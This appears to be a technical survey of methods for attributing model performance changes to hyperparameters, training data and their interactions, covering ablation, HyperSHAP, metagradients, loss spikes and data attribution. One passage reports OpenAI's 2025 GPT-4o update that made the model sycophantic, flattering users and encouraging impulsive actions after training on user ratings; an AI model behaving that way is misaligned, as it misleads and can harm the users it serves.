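On its own, the new learning rate lowers accuracy by 10 points and the new batch size lowers it by 2. Accuracy drops by the other 8 points only when the team makes both changes. The path attributes those 8 points to whichever hyperparameter comes second, and either order is valid. If the team can undo only one change, it should restore the old learning rate. That would raise accuracy to 78, while restoring the old batch size would raise it only to 70.

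Fawcett and Hoos choose the order by testing every remaining switch in each round and keeping the one that gives the best performance. In the example, this means switching the batch size first. Because they compare only one step at a time, they can miss a better path, so they run the procedure in both directions. The two directions always give the same path with two hyperparameters, but can differ with more.

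The method was tested on five tuning problems for programs that solve logic, optimisation and planning problems. For each one, an automatic tuner had changed between 20 and 35 settings, but four or fewer of those changes accounted for over 95% of the improvement. For one logic solver, a single setting accounted for 99.92% of it. Switching four of that solver's 21 changed settings gave slightly better results on new problems than switching all 21.

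An earlier functional ANOVA of the same solver attributed only 76% of the improvement to the separate effects of individual settings. Fawcett and Hoos suggest that the crucial setting matters more among good configurations than across the whole range. Klein and Hutter later found something similar in neural networks.

A path can also pass through configurations that perform worse than both its ends. Two recipes may perform equally well because the settings within each one work well together, while a mixture of the two performs badly. A developer who tested only the first switch would then conclude that the new value hurts performance, although it works well with the rest of the new recipe.

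If p hyperparameters differ, a full path takes up to p(p + 1)/2 new configurations, or 21 for six hyperparameters and 325 for 25. For a neural network, each configuration means at least one training run. Fawcett and Hoos reduced the work by dropping weak candidates early. *Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates* (Biedenkapp, Lindauer and colleagues, 2017) replaced the runs with predictions from a surrogate model fitted to results that the tuner had already collected. This made the analysis 33 to 14,727 times faster. Both papers tested solvers, so they don't show how well the methods work for neural networks, where seed noise affects every step of the path.

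### Tunability and HyperSHAP

A hyperparameter's tunability is how much performance improves when developers tune it instead of leaving it at a good default value. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, proposed ways to measure this improvement and applied them to six common algorithms on 38 datasets. They calculated the defaults from performance on many datasets, so that the measured improvement would not include gains from correcting a poor default.

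Tunability can also be measured for a whole algorithm. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) tested 500 configurations of each algorithm on 200 datasets. It rated support vector machines and gradient boosting as highly tunable, and decision trees and random forests as the least tunable. Van Rijn and Hutter found that some random forest hyperparameters have high variance shares, but tuning them may still bring little gain. However, the 2021 paper measures tunability by the standard deviation of the gains across datasets, so an algorithm that gained exactly 5 points on every dataset would score zero.

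*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) combines ablation, variance and tunability in one framework based on the Shapley value. In the invented example, the learning rate accounts for 10 or 18 of the lost points, depending on the order in which the two hyperparameters are changed. Its Shapley value is the average over the orders, 14, and the value for batch size is 6. These values split the 8 points of interaction equally between the two hyperparameters, but HyperSHAP can also report the interaction separately.

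A Shapley calculation needs a rule that gives a value to every set of contributors. Game theorists call such a rule a *game*, and the choice of game determines what the result means. HyperSHAP has four main games:

| Game | Value of a set of hyperparameters |
|---|---|
| Ablation | Performance when these hyperparameters have their new values and the others keep their old ones |
| Sensitivity | Variance in performance when these hyperparameters vary and the others stay at their defaults |
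| Tunability | Best performance available by tuning these hyperparameters and leaving the others at their defaults |
| Optimizer bias | How far a particular search method falls short of that best performance |

The Ablation game explains a particular change. The Sensitivity game is closely related to functional ANOVA, and Wever and colleagues use an artificial example to show how it differs from the Tunability game. In the example, two hyperparameters each add one point when they have the right value. One has two values to choose from and the other has, say, ten. If every value is equally likely, the variances are 0.25 and 0.09, so the first hyperparameter seems almost three times as important in the Sensitivity game. In the Tunability game, each is worth one point if its default is wrong and nothing if its default is right.

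They also analysed a transformer language model. A search had found a better configuration than the default, and the Ablation game attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. In the Tunability game, however, the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum (how strongly past gradients affect each update) were equally important, with a negative interaction, meaning that their benefits overlapped. The search improved the model by changing the learning rate, but it could have achieved a similar improvement by changing the momentum instead. Attributing the improvement to the learning rate is therefore correct for that search, but it does not show that the old learning rate was the only problem.

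Results from a single model cannot establish which hyperparameters matter for language models in general, but larger collections of results mostly cover other kinds of model. Garouani and Barhrhouj's MetaSHAP uses more than nine million past results to predict which hyperparameters will matter on a new dataset before anyone trains on it. It finds similar datasets, fits a surrogate model to their results and calculates Shapley values from the surrogate. Garouani and Barhrhouj tested it with 14 classifiers on 164 classification datasets, so its rankings offer little guidance on, for example, weight decay in a large language model.

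Wever and colleagues compared HyperSHAP with functional ANOVA by using each method to pick the two most important hyperparameters of a neural network, then tuning only those two. HyperSHAP's pairs led to better performance, and the Tunability game did better than the Sensitivity game. This is evidence that HyperSHAP is better for deciding what to tune, which is the purpose of the Tunability game. The experiment did not test which method better explains a past change in performance.

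Interactions were common in their experiments, but those among up to three hyperparameters explained nearly all of the performance differences. The researchers also examined the surrogate inside a widely used search program. In a search of about 6,000 evaluations, it identified the most important hyperparameters early but needed many more evaluations to get the interactions right. A surrogate fitted to a short search may therefore estimate separate effects reasonably well but interactions poorly.

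### Metagradients for hyperparameters

A metagradient for a hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, is the slope of the performance measure with respect to that hyperparameter, so it describes the effect of a very small change in it.

In an invented example, a model with one parameter θ starts at 0 and takes two gradient descent steps toward the number 4, with learning rate η. Its final loss, half the squared error, is 8(1 − η)⁴. At η = 0.1, the loss is 5.25 and its slope with respect to η, the metagradient, is −23.3. The slope predicts that raising η to 0.11 will lower the loss by 0.233, close to the actual fall of 0.229. If η is raised to 0.5 instead, the predicted fall is 9.3, which is more than the whole loss, and the actual fall is 4.75. A metagradient can therefore explain the effect of a small change in the learning rate, but not necessarily that of a large one.

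Influence functions can't provide this slope for the learning rate, because they describe a minimum of the loss, whose position doesn't depend on the size of the steps taken to reach it. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out that such methods work only for hyperparameters that appear in the loss, such as weight decay. Their method uses REPLAY to differentiate through the training steps, so it can also handle hyperparameters outside the loss, such as the learning rate.

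Engstrom and colleagues tested the method on the learning-rate schedule of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The schedule set the learning rate at evenly spaced points, and the rate changed steadily between them. Starting from a poor, constant learning rate, they trained the model, calculated the slope of the validation loss with respect to the learning rate at each point, and moved each rate in the direction that would lower the loss. After 50 rounds, the schedule performed as well as the best of more than 1,000 standard schedules from a grid search.

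If each metagradient takes as much computation as three to five training runs, as with MAGIC, 50 rounds would equal 150 to 250 runs, well below 1,000. But the rounds must run one after another, while a grid search can train many models at once. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using metagradients for a small number of hyperparameters that grid searches have already tuned well. They see more promise in using them for hyperparameters too numerous for a grid search, such as a separate learning rate for each layer.

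This experiment provides only limited support for attribution. The method used only the sign of each slope, so the result shows that the slopes pointed in useful directions, but not that they accurately predict how much performance will change. Like MAGIC, the calculation requires smooth training. For standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite, and the changes that fix this can slightly lower accuracy. A choice between two optimizers or activation functions has no slope unless researchers find a way to blend the options.

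### Comparing the cost

The table shows roughly how much training each approach needs for six hyperparameters, in addition to training the old configuration.

| Approach | What it explains | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA | Variation across a range of configurations | At least 150 runs per dataset in van Rijn and Hutter's study |
| Ablation path | A particular change, in one order | Up to 21 runs |
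| HyperSHAP, Ablation game | A particular change, averaged over all orders | 63 runs |
| HyperSHAP, Tunability game | The improvement available from tuning | 63 searches, each with many runs |
| Metagradient | A very small change to any continuous hyperparameter | The equivalent of 3 to 5 runs |

A surrogate can replace many of these runs if a team has already tried a wide range of configurations. Without those results, a team that has changed only two or three hyperparameters can train all four or eight combinations of old and new values. These combinations cover every ablation path, so the team can calculate the Shapley values and interactions directly.

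The counts assume one seed per configuration, which is often too few. If the variance between runs is 0.21, as in the earlier invented example, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.65 points. An estimate of the interaction between two hyperparameters combines four runs and has a standard error of 0.92 points. Halving either error takes four times as many runs.

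## Can the effects of data and hyperparameters be separated when both change?

Suppose a team changes its training data and learning rate at the same time, and its model's score falls from 70 to 64 (the scores are invented). Training two more models, each with only one of the changes, would cover all four combinations of old and new data and learning rates.

| | Old learning rate | New learning rate |
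|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | 70 | 69 |
| **New data** | 68 | 64 |

The new data alone lowers the score by 2 points, and the new learning rate alone lowers it by 1. Together they lower it by 6, so the remaining 3 points come from their interaction.

Shapley values divide the whole 6-point drop between the two changes by averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders. The new data lowers the score by 2 points if the team introduces it first and by 5 if second (69 − 64), so its share is 3.5 points. The new learning rate lowers the score by 1 point if introduced first and by 4 if second, so its share is 2.5 points.

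This gives each change half of the interaction, which is a convention. Another rule might divide the 3 points in proportion to the separate effects, giving the data 4 points in total and the learning rate 2. Both rules fit the same four scores, and no further training run could show that either rule is right. The team can, however, measure the effect of undoing one change by retraining. Restoring the old data recovers 5 points and restoring the old learning rate recovers 4, and neither figure matches a Shapley share.

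Even the size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If each change alone cuts a score from 80 to 40, each has an effect of 40 points, and adding the two effects predicts a score of 0. If the score with both changes is actually 20, there is a large interaction in points. Measured as ratios, there is no interaction, because each change halves the score whether or not the other is present.

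A team that has only the first and last models, with scores of 70 and 64, can't tell how much of the drop came from the new data, the new learning rate, or their interaction. A model trained with only the new data might score 64, and one with only the new learning rate might score 70, in which case the data explains the whole drop. If those scores were reversed, the learning rate would explain it, and if both were 70, the whole drop would come from the interaction. First-order methods such as metagradients can estimate the separate effects of small changes without training these two additional models, but they add the effects together and so leave out the interaction.

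### Why data and learning rate interact

Data and hyperparameters interact in part because gradient descent uses the learning rate to scale the effect of every batch. Even excellent documents change a model very little if it trains on them when the learning rate is close to zero.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-by-two experiment on a small language model, which compared two learning-rate schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated data in the last 10% of training. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, while the WSD (warmup-stable-decay) schedule holds it constant and lowers it over the last 10%. WSD with curated data gave the best score, 38.10, but under the cosine schedule, curated data slightly lowered the score. The report conjectures that the model needs time to adapt to the new mixture and that the learning rate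 at the end of the cosine schedule is too low for this. Seed noise could also explain such a small drop. If the drop is real, whether curated data helps depends on the schedule.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger set of experiments, consisting of 19 sweeps over both kinds of schedule. In the best combinations, the learning rate began to fall only after the mid-training data (the more specialised data that developers add late in training) had entered the mixture. Similarly, in the paper's mathematical model, saving all of this data for the end is optimal with a constant learning rate but may not be if the rate decays steeply enough.

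The measured effect of a learning rate also depends on when developers measure it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the open language model OLMo 2, compares several peak learning rates. Higher rates gave a lower training loss at first, but lower rates eventually did better. For rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, this change came well after 200 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have wrongly favoured the higher rate. The difference almost disappeared once the developers lowered the rate to zero over another 50 to 100 billion tokens.

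They also finished training at both learning rates with 100 billion tokens of high-quality data. The average scores on a set of general benchmarks were 73.8 and 73.9, but the model with the higher rate scored 2.8 points better on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. The report says this finding needs more study. A team that looked only at the general average would have concluded that the learning rate made no difference.

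### Controlled grids

The most direct way to isolate the effect of data is to train many models that differ only in their training data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models across 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Some corpora came from different sources, while others were versions of the same source with different filtering or with one component, such as code, removed.

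Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can show which corpus is better for a large one. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave better results at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters, where they averaged over three seeds. The ranking from models with 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the roughly 60 errors presumably involve corpora that are nearly equal in quality, although the researchers also saw frequent crossovers, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several sizes did no better than a ranking from one size for the same compute.

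The reliability of predictions varied a lot between benchmarks. Small models predicted the results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, using a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the large runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only predictions from partly trained copies of the large models beat guessing. A benchmark was easier to predict if scores varied little between seeds or differed widely between corpora. Replacing accuracy with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer often improved predictions from small models, and it raised the share of correct predictions on two programming benchmarks from roughly chance to 80%.

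These results suggest investigating a change in a large model by running the two-by-two experiment on small ones, which takes less compute. Magnusson and colleagues trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. A model with 150 million parameters therefore takes about 2% of the compute of one with a billion, and four of them take about 9%. However, *DataDecide* supports using small models this way only to compare data, not hyperparameters. The researchers set the learning rate and batch size by a fixed rule for each model size, so that badly chosen hyperparameters would not distort the comparison between corpora. As a result, the grid doesn't show how the ranking of corpora would change with another learning rate. Functional ANOVA could treat the corpus as one more hyperparameter, but only if the grid varied both the corpus and the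 other hyperparameters.

Noise between runs also makes the interaction hard to estimate. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points of accuracy on most tasks. With that much noise and one run of each combination, an estimate of the interaction would have a standard error of 4 points, which is larger than the 3-point interaction in the invented example. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 64 runs in all.

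Researchers can use the same approach to separate the effects of data selection and data order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) studies curriculum learning, which presents training data from easiest to hardest. If such a run stops early, the model never sees the hardest documents, so a good result could come from the order or from leaving those documents out. The researchers shuffled the data used up to the best checkpoint and retrained on it. The resulting models did better than models trained on a random sample of all the data, but worse than models that saw the same data in order, so both selection and order contributed.

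### Regression across existing models

Developers have already released many language models with different data and designs, so a regression across them requires no new training. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They used each model's architecture and data composition to predict its scores on 12 benchmarks. Many developers had not fully disclosed their data, so the researchers also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and classified the texts. For models with known data, the share of web-like text in the output correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in the training data.

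Liu and colleagues made their predictions with a collection of decision trees, which they tested on models left out of the fitting. The table shows the average error in percentage points for four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model size and number of tokens only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 6.04 | 5.10 |
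| MMLU (general knowledge, with five worked examples) | 3.97 | 3.54 |

Across the benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28%. Data composition and scale mattered most, while other architectural choices had minor effects. Models trained on more code did better at programming but worse on several language tasks, and 15–25% code seemed to balance the two. Models that generated more web-like text scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The remaining errors of 3.5 to 7 points on these four benchmarks are about as large as the changes developers usually want to explain. The method can therefore suggest causes of a decline but can't account for a particular decline.

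*Confounding* is a more serious problem. Developers who change their data usually change other things too. Suppose that 100 teams each train one model, 50 with the old data and old learning rate from the invented example and 50 with the new data and new learning rate. A regression on all 100 scores could measure the 6-point difference very precisely, but the scores would cover only two of the four combinations of data and learning rate. If the regression's features included the data but not the learning rate, it would attribute all 6 points to the data.

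This applies to the study because Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their features may omit relevant details, particularly about optimisation. They also point to trends over time and to developers choosing which models to release. They describe their findings as observational and say that causal claims require experiments.

They ran some of these experiments by training 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of data. The results mostly agreed with the regression. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% gave a better balance between language and programming. The results for web data were less clear, since a model trained on 50% web text had a slightly lower loss on TruthfulQA than one trained on 30%. These runs are much stronger evidence of cause than the regression, but the models were small and each was trained on only 10 billion tokens.

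### Comparing procedures and stages

A change of hyperparameters can alter what a model learns from the same data. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, look for such differences in the datamodel weights for each test item. The method has four steps:

- Fit datamodels for both training procedures on the same training set, and scale each list of weights to length 1.
- For each test item, subtract the part of the first procedure's list that points in the same direction as the second's. With two training examples and invented weights of (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.6), so only the first procedure relies on the second example.
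- Find patterns that recur in these remainders across many test items, and look at the items that fit each pattern best.
- Guess what feature the items share, add it to other images, and measure how models from both procedures respond.

In one case study, Shah and colleagues trained one set of CIFAR-10 classifiers with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256, which averaged 93% accuracy, and another with a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024, which averaged 89%. The method picked out a group of trucks photographed from the front, which suggested that the second set relied more on rectangular shapes. The researchers tested this by adding a small rectangular pattern to images, which raised the second set's confidence in "truck" by 7 percentage points and the first set's by 2.

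The experiment shows that hyperparameters affect which features a model learns from its data, but not how much of the 4-point accuracy gap comes from rectangles. It also changed the learning rate and batch size together, so it can't separate their effects. The effect of hyperparameters on what a model learns may partly explain why Lee and colleagues' block rankings did not transfer between runs with different batch sizes or optimizers.

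In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) attribute performance to stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. They define the effect of a stage as the difference between the final model's performance and what it would have been without that stage's updates. Their estimate resembles SGD-influence, but it removes whole updates rather than one example's gradient, sums the effects of all steps in the stage, and accounts for momentum and weight decay.

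To test the method, the researchers trained models in three stages with different data, then retrained without each stage in turn. The estimated and actual effects on individual test examples had correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 for a classifier of toxic comments and 0.55 to 0.84 for a classifier of hair colour in photographs. These correlations measure how well the method predicts which test examples a stage helps, not how well it ranks the stages.

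Another experiment comes closer to testing the ranking. The comment classifier had partly learned to associate toxicity with mentions of race, gender or religion. Zhang and colleagues divided its training into ten stages and estimated how much each had contributed to this association. The association weakened when they retrained without the three highest-scoring stages and strengthened when they retrained without the two negative-scoring stages.

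A stage's score still combines the effects of its data and its hyperparameters, because each update depends on both. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through training, the scores of the later steps fell, as expected. But if a fine-tuning stage introduced new data and a new learning rate together, it would get a single score for both changes. The estimate is also a sum of first-order effects, and the researchers leave open whether it can work for large models. A team that saved the checkpoint from before the stage can separate the effects directly by rerunning only that stage with each combination of old and new data and hyperparameters.

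### Loss spikes

A *loss spike* is a sudden rise in the loss during training. Spikes are useful for separating causes because developers can rerun training from a checkpoint saved just before the spike. The two possible causes are the batches of data and the state of the training run, meaning the parameters and the optimizer's running averages. If the same batches cause a spike from many different checkpoints, the cause is probably the data. If a checkpoint leads to a spike whatever data follows, the cause is probably the state. If only one particular combination leads to a spike, the cause is an interaction between the two.

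*COPUS* (2026) recounts that the loss spiked roughly 20 times while Google trained the 540-billion-parameter version of its language model PaLM. Each time, the developers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike, and the run recovered. Skipping the batch would work whether it was bad in itself or harmful only in combination with the model's state at that moment, so we can't tell from the recovery which was the case.

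Some spikes have a clear source in the data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two spikes at the beginning of training to unusually repetitive text, such as a single token repeated through an entire sequence. In OLMo 2's training, the batches where spikes occurred also contained many long repeated sequences, but the same sequences appeared in batches without spikes. A sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one, or with one data order but not after reshuffling. Excluding these repeated sequences from the loss eliminated many, but not all, of the spikes in the size of the gradient.

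They also tested changes to the settings and architecture. Their *spike score* is the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. The table shows the scores for gradient size.

| Change | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| New rule for the initial parameters | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Two changes to how the network rescales its internal values | 0.108 | 0.069 |
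| No weight decay on the parameters that represent tokens | 0.16 | 0.092 |

The rows start from different baselines, so they do not show which change matters most. In the first row, the developers had deliberately made the baseline unstable by shortening the learning rate warmup. The second row contains another interaction, because neither rescaling change gave good results by itself. The final OLMo 2 run combined all of these changes with filtered data and was much more stable than its predecessor. The separate experiments show that several of the changes helped, but not how much each contributed to the overall improvement.

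Other teams have found that the state matters more than any particular batch. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that skipping high-loss batches and restoring an earlier optimizer state only delayed the spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which describes a set of chemistry models, tested possible causes of spikes one after another. Changing the numerical precision or the tokenization made no difference, and spikes occurred with several shuffles of the data. A much lower learning rate prevented them but led to a higher final loss.

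The data may still contribute to training spikes. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) shows that two runs with different initial parameters can spike at different steps, so a single bad example is usually not the cause. The paper instead connects spikes to heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are relatively common. In that case, the cause would be the dataset as a whole rather than any individual example.

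*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the largest recent case, a run with 375 billion parameters. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers restarted from step 199,500 ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps. At a later stretch, the developers restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, but training got past it only after they went back to step 200,000. If the batches came in the same order each time, the data alone can't have been the cause, because the run passed the same batches from an earlier starting point. One of the six earlier attempts also avoided the spike, which suggests that small numerical differences between restarts can affect the outcome.

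A spike can occur even when the data doesn't vary. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². As in SGD-influence, each step multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c the curvature. If ηc is greater than 2, this factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then falls as the parameters reach a flatter region. The curvature there is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/0.95, or 2.11. The paper leaves open whether spikes in large training runs work this way.

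Spikes also may not explain a worse final model. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trains a model on biological data, compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and finds no meaningful difference in validation loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can bring benchmark scores down almost to chance. It skips the update when a spike occurs and returns the data to the training set at a random later point. Benchmark scores kept improving, which suggests that most of this data was harmless when used later.

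### A post-mortem with several changes

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's explanation involves several changes, including a new reward signal (a number that training is designed to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company said that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI thought its efforts to better use feedback, memory and fresher data might together have contributed.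 The newsletter Interconnects notes that the company had also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

Withdrawing the update reversed the changes to the model all at once, so it could not show which ones mattered. Testing every combination of feedback, memory and fresher data would take eight versions of the model, or sixteen if the system prompt were also varied.

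Training on a reward also makes the data harder to define. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, receives a reward for each and then trains on them. Changing the learning rate changes the model, which changes the answers it later generates and trains on. A team that varies the learning rate can keep the prompts and the reward rule fixed, but it can't keep the answers the same.

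Tracing a behaviour to particular answers is difficult too. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model through this kind of training, then tested whether attribution methods could find the steps that taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of three seeds, it matched or beat the best method designed to find the behaviour. After Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the scores of individual answers changed from seed to seed and when the same model generated new answers.

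## How accurate is data attribution for language models?

Researchers judge attribution methods for language models with three kinds of test:

- In a *retraining test*, they remove some of the data, train again and compare the result with the method's prediction. This directly checks what attribution is meant to estimate, but it takes many training runs.
- In a *retrieval test*, they check whether the method gives its highest scores to documents known to have taught the model something. A single trained model may be enough. However, a document can state a fact without being the reason the model knows it, and the test does not measure the size of any effect.
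- In a *task test*, they use the scores for a practical purpose, such as removing toxic text, and measure how well this works. Success shows that the scores are useful, but not that they are accurate, since a text classifier that ignores the model altogether may work just as well.

A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Predicting the results of retraining

In retraining tests on Gemma-2B, MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect, while older methods did no better than chance. Such tests are hard to run on larger models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, describes the LDS as infeasible at larger scales because it takes hundreds of training runs.

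Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that poor results in leave-one-out tests can come from seed noise rather than a failure of influence functions. Suppose that removing a document lowers accuracy by 0.01 points on average, and that the variance between runs is 0.21, as in the earlier invented example. With independent seeds, a team would need about 17,000 runs with the document and 17,000 without it to reduce the standard error to half the effect. With ten runs of each kind, noise could make even a perfect prediction look wrong.

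Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict how removing a training example changes the whole distribution of outcomes. They train several models on all the data, use an influence estimate to adjust each model's output as if the example had been missing, and compare the original outputs with the adjusted ones. The comparison can use the means, the variances or a distance between the two distributions. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find training images whose removal would make results vary less between seeds, and the results did vary less after retraining without those images. The LDS would not measure the accuracy of this prediction, because it tests only predictions of the mean, so they suggest versions of it for other properties of the distribution.

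In the one-parameter case used to explain SOURCE, the effect calculated by tracing training step by step approached the influence-function estimate over a long run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for losses with many minima, if training settles at a minimum and some other conditions hold, such as a suitably falling learning rate. On a small regression task, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The result may not carry over to language models, because these experiments used small networks and developers often stop training a language model well before it reaches a minimum.

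### Retrieving the data that taught a property

A retrieval test requires knowing which documents taught the model something. To find out, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without text that had a given property, either one of four grammatical patterns or a set of facts. They kept only the test items that the model trained on the full data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

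The table gives the best result among three influence methods: K-FAC, TrackStar and a plain comparison of gradients. The scores are differences between a correct test sentence and an incorrect one. The last column compares them with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight.

| Property | Test sentences (correct / incorrect) | Relevant items in top ten | Keyword search |
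|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from mixed public text | | Up to 35% | Worse |
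| Facts, from Wikipedia | | Up to 26% | Worse |

The figures for facts are low but far above chance. If 50 of five million sentences support a fact, ten sentences chosen at random would almost never include one of them.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. The plain gradient comparison was consistently the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

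Many of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highly were related to the property. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model named only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Only 19% named both. Fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the total and overlapped with the other groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

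Some of these sentences may not be errors. The Wikipedia model got 20.5% of the facts that its training data supported right, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got 17.3%. Models can evidently get many facts right without seeing them stated, for instance by learning which answers are common, so a sentence that mentions only Paris may have had an effect. The scoring was also stricter than the filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant only if it named both things in the fact, but their filter also removed sentences that named only one if that name was rare. Retraining without the retrieved sentences would show whether they affected the model's answers.

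In practice, developers usually have no matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Using the correct sentence alone made little difference for quantifiers, word order and facts, but was not enough to find the relevant data for reflexives and words that need a negative.

### Why repeated facts are hard to trace

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented the facts they taught the model, so that no other data could have taught it the answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on two kinds of document. One described new functions that always return the same value, and the other gave arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The test questions used wording that did not appear in the training documents. For a fact taught by N documents, *recall* was the share of those documents that the attribution method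 ranked in its top N.

With 50 functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, stayed below 0.35. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK's recall dropped to zero regardless of the number of documents per function. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method's recall exceeded 0.32.

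Some decline in the individual scores is expected, because removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact changes little, as in the earlier example of ten identical documents. But an unrelated document should have no effect on the answer, so the 50 should still rank above it.

Yu and colleagues trace the problem to how methods combine the scores of a document's tokens. Only a few tokens carry the evidence for a fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. Suppose a 100-token document states a fact, and the token with the answer scores 8 while the others score 0. The average is 0.08. An unrelated document in which every token scores 0.1 averages 0.1, so it ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document gives 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second, which puts them in the right order.

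The ordinary training loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues replace this loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), when they compute the scores. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

gradient of ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

At p = 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the size of the other gradient, while at p = 0.5 it is half the size. A token that states a well-learned fact therefore has little effect under the ordinary loss. Repeating a fact probably makes the model more confident about it, which may be one reason recall falls.

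In one setting with 50 documents per function and irrelevant look-alikes, a simple product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all settings, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods to which both applied.

The new score no longer estimates what would happen without the document, because the model was trained with the ordinary loss. A retraining test is therefore needed to show that the change does more than improve retrieval. Yu and colleagues ran one on FTRACE-TREX, an existing set of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds, and measured how far factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found data that mattered more. The table gives the results for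 the largest removal.

| Method | Fall with standard score | Fall with corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Product of gradients | 7% | 23% |

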